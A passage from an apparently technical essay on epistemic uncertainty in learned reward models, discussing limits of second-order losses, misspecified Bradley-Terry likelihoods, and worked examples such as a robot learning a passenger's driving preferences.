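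A trained network may not reach the optimum. The same weights produce the concentration τ for every input, so τ may be lower for unfamiliar prompts simply because training raised it less there. One could test whether ICRM is more accurate when τ is high by comparing pairs with the same number of steering comparisons and similar values of μ. Hong and colleagues' main steering tests use only μ, so they don't check this.

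### One label at a time cannot teach a width

The problem extends beyond ICRM. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman) examines networks that output a distribution over probabilities. A network can learn to predict an ordinary probability because the training data contain outcomes drawn from the true one, and standard losses are lowest on average when the prediction matches it. There is no such target for a distribution over probabilities, because each input has a single fixed true probability and no dataset could contain a sample of different ones.

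In the coin-toss example, the network's best output without a KL penalty is the same spike at 0.75 after either three heads in four tosses or 300 heads in 400. With a penalty, as in ICRM, the width of the output distribution depends on the penalty's weight and on the prior.

A different loss probably wouldn't solve the problem. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) concluded that no meaningful loss seems to give a network an incentive to report its true epistemic uncertainty.

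That result concerns losses that compare a distribution with one outcome at a time. Several choices by the same person contain more information. For the user who has picked one short answer and one long one, a model that spreads its probability across user types and a model that puts it all on z = 0.42 make the same prediction for the next choice. But the probability that the next two choices about length will match is 82 percent under the first model and 51 percent under the second. Training a network on pairs of choices could therefore teach it which model is right. VPL has some of this advantage because it uses a single hidden vector to explain several of a person's choices, whereas ICRM's training data don't record who made each choice.

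Ensembles, Laplace approximations and random walks partly avoid the criticism, because their width comes from the range of rewards that fit the data. But they don't measure uncertainty objectively either. *Pitfalls* points out that a more flexible set of hypotheses produces more epistemic uncertainty from the same data, and that most methods have settings that directly affect how much they report.

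### A confident posterior over the wrong rewards

All these methods also assume a known model of how rewards produce choices. *RewardUQ* explicitly states the usual assumption that each answer has one fixed reward and that the Bradley-Terry formula accounts for all the randomness in people's labels. If this is false, more data can make the posterior narrower without making it more accurate. The posterior concentrates on the rewards whose predicted choices are closest to the actual ones, and those rewards may rank answers incorrectly.

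Consider a passenger teaching a robot to drive. One unit of speed is worth 1 to her and one unit of distance from other cars is worth 1.2. Half the questions compare drives that differ by one unit of speed, and the other half compare drives that differ by four units of distance. In a fifth of the comparisons she isn't paying attention and picks at random.

She will choose the faster drive 68 percent of the time and the drive with more distance 89 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits these frequencies with reward gaps of 0.78 and 2.13, or 0.78 per unit of speed and 0.53 per unit of distance. These weights wrongly imply that speed matters more to her. Random picks shrink large gaps more than small ones because they limit even an obvious choice to 90 percent.

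If her choices match these frequencies, a Laplace approximation with a flat prior gives the wrong ranking a 77 percent probability after 50 questions of each kind and 99 percent after 500 of each. The fitted model would also pass a calibration test on similar questions, because its predictions of 68 and 89 percent match her choice frequencies. The error appears only when she chooses between a drive with one more unit of speed and a drive with one more unit of distance. She would pick the second 54 percent of the time, while the model predicts 44 percent.

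One fix is to include the random picks in the likelihood by replacing σ(gap) with 0.1 + 0.8σ(gap). With enough data, this recovers the true weights of 1 and 1.2. If the robot doesn't know how often she is distracted, it has to estimate that too, and two observed frequencies can't determine three unknowns. It could estimate this rate by adding some questions with obvious answers, since she would get about one in ten of those wrong.

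Noise can also vary from answer to answer. *RewardUQ* describes reward models that add Gaussian noise to each answer's reward and learn its variance. This noise moves the predicted probabilities towards 50 percent. For example, a reward gap of 2 normally gives a probability of 88 percent, but only about 73 percent if the two answers' noise variances add up to 8. Nadagouda and colleagues' choice model also allows for people choosing unreliably between options that have little in common. These changes help only if they match how people choose.

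A more general fix is to learn less from each comparison. *Pitfalls* describes work by Bissiri and colleagues that extends Bayes' rule to cases where nobody knows how the data arose. The posterior is then the distribution that minimizes an expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior, and the loss doesn't have to be a log-likelihood. In a simple version, each comparison counts for a tenth of its usual weight. The passenger's 500 questions of each kind would then count as 50, and the belief in the wrong ranking would be 77 percent instead of 99. This only delays the false confidence, because 5,000 questions of each kind would bring the belief back to 99 percent.

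A different kind of question, a direct choice between one more unit of speed and one more unit of distance, would expose the mistake. About a hundred of these would usually be enough to cast doubt on the predicted 44 percent. But once the posterior puts 99 percent probability on her valuing a particular one more, selecting questions by information gain will give these choices a low priority.
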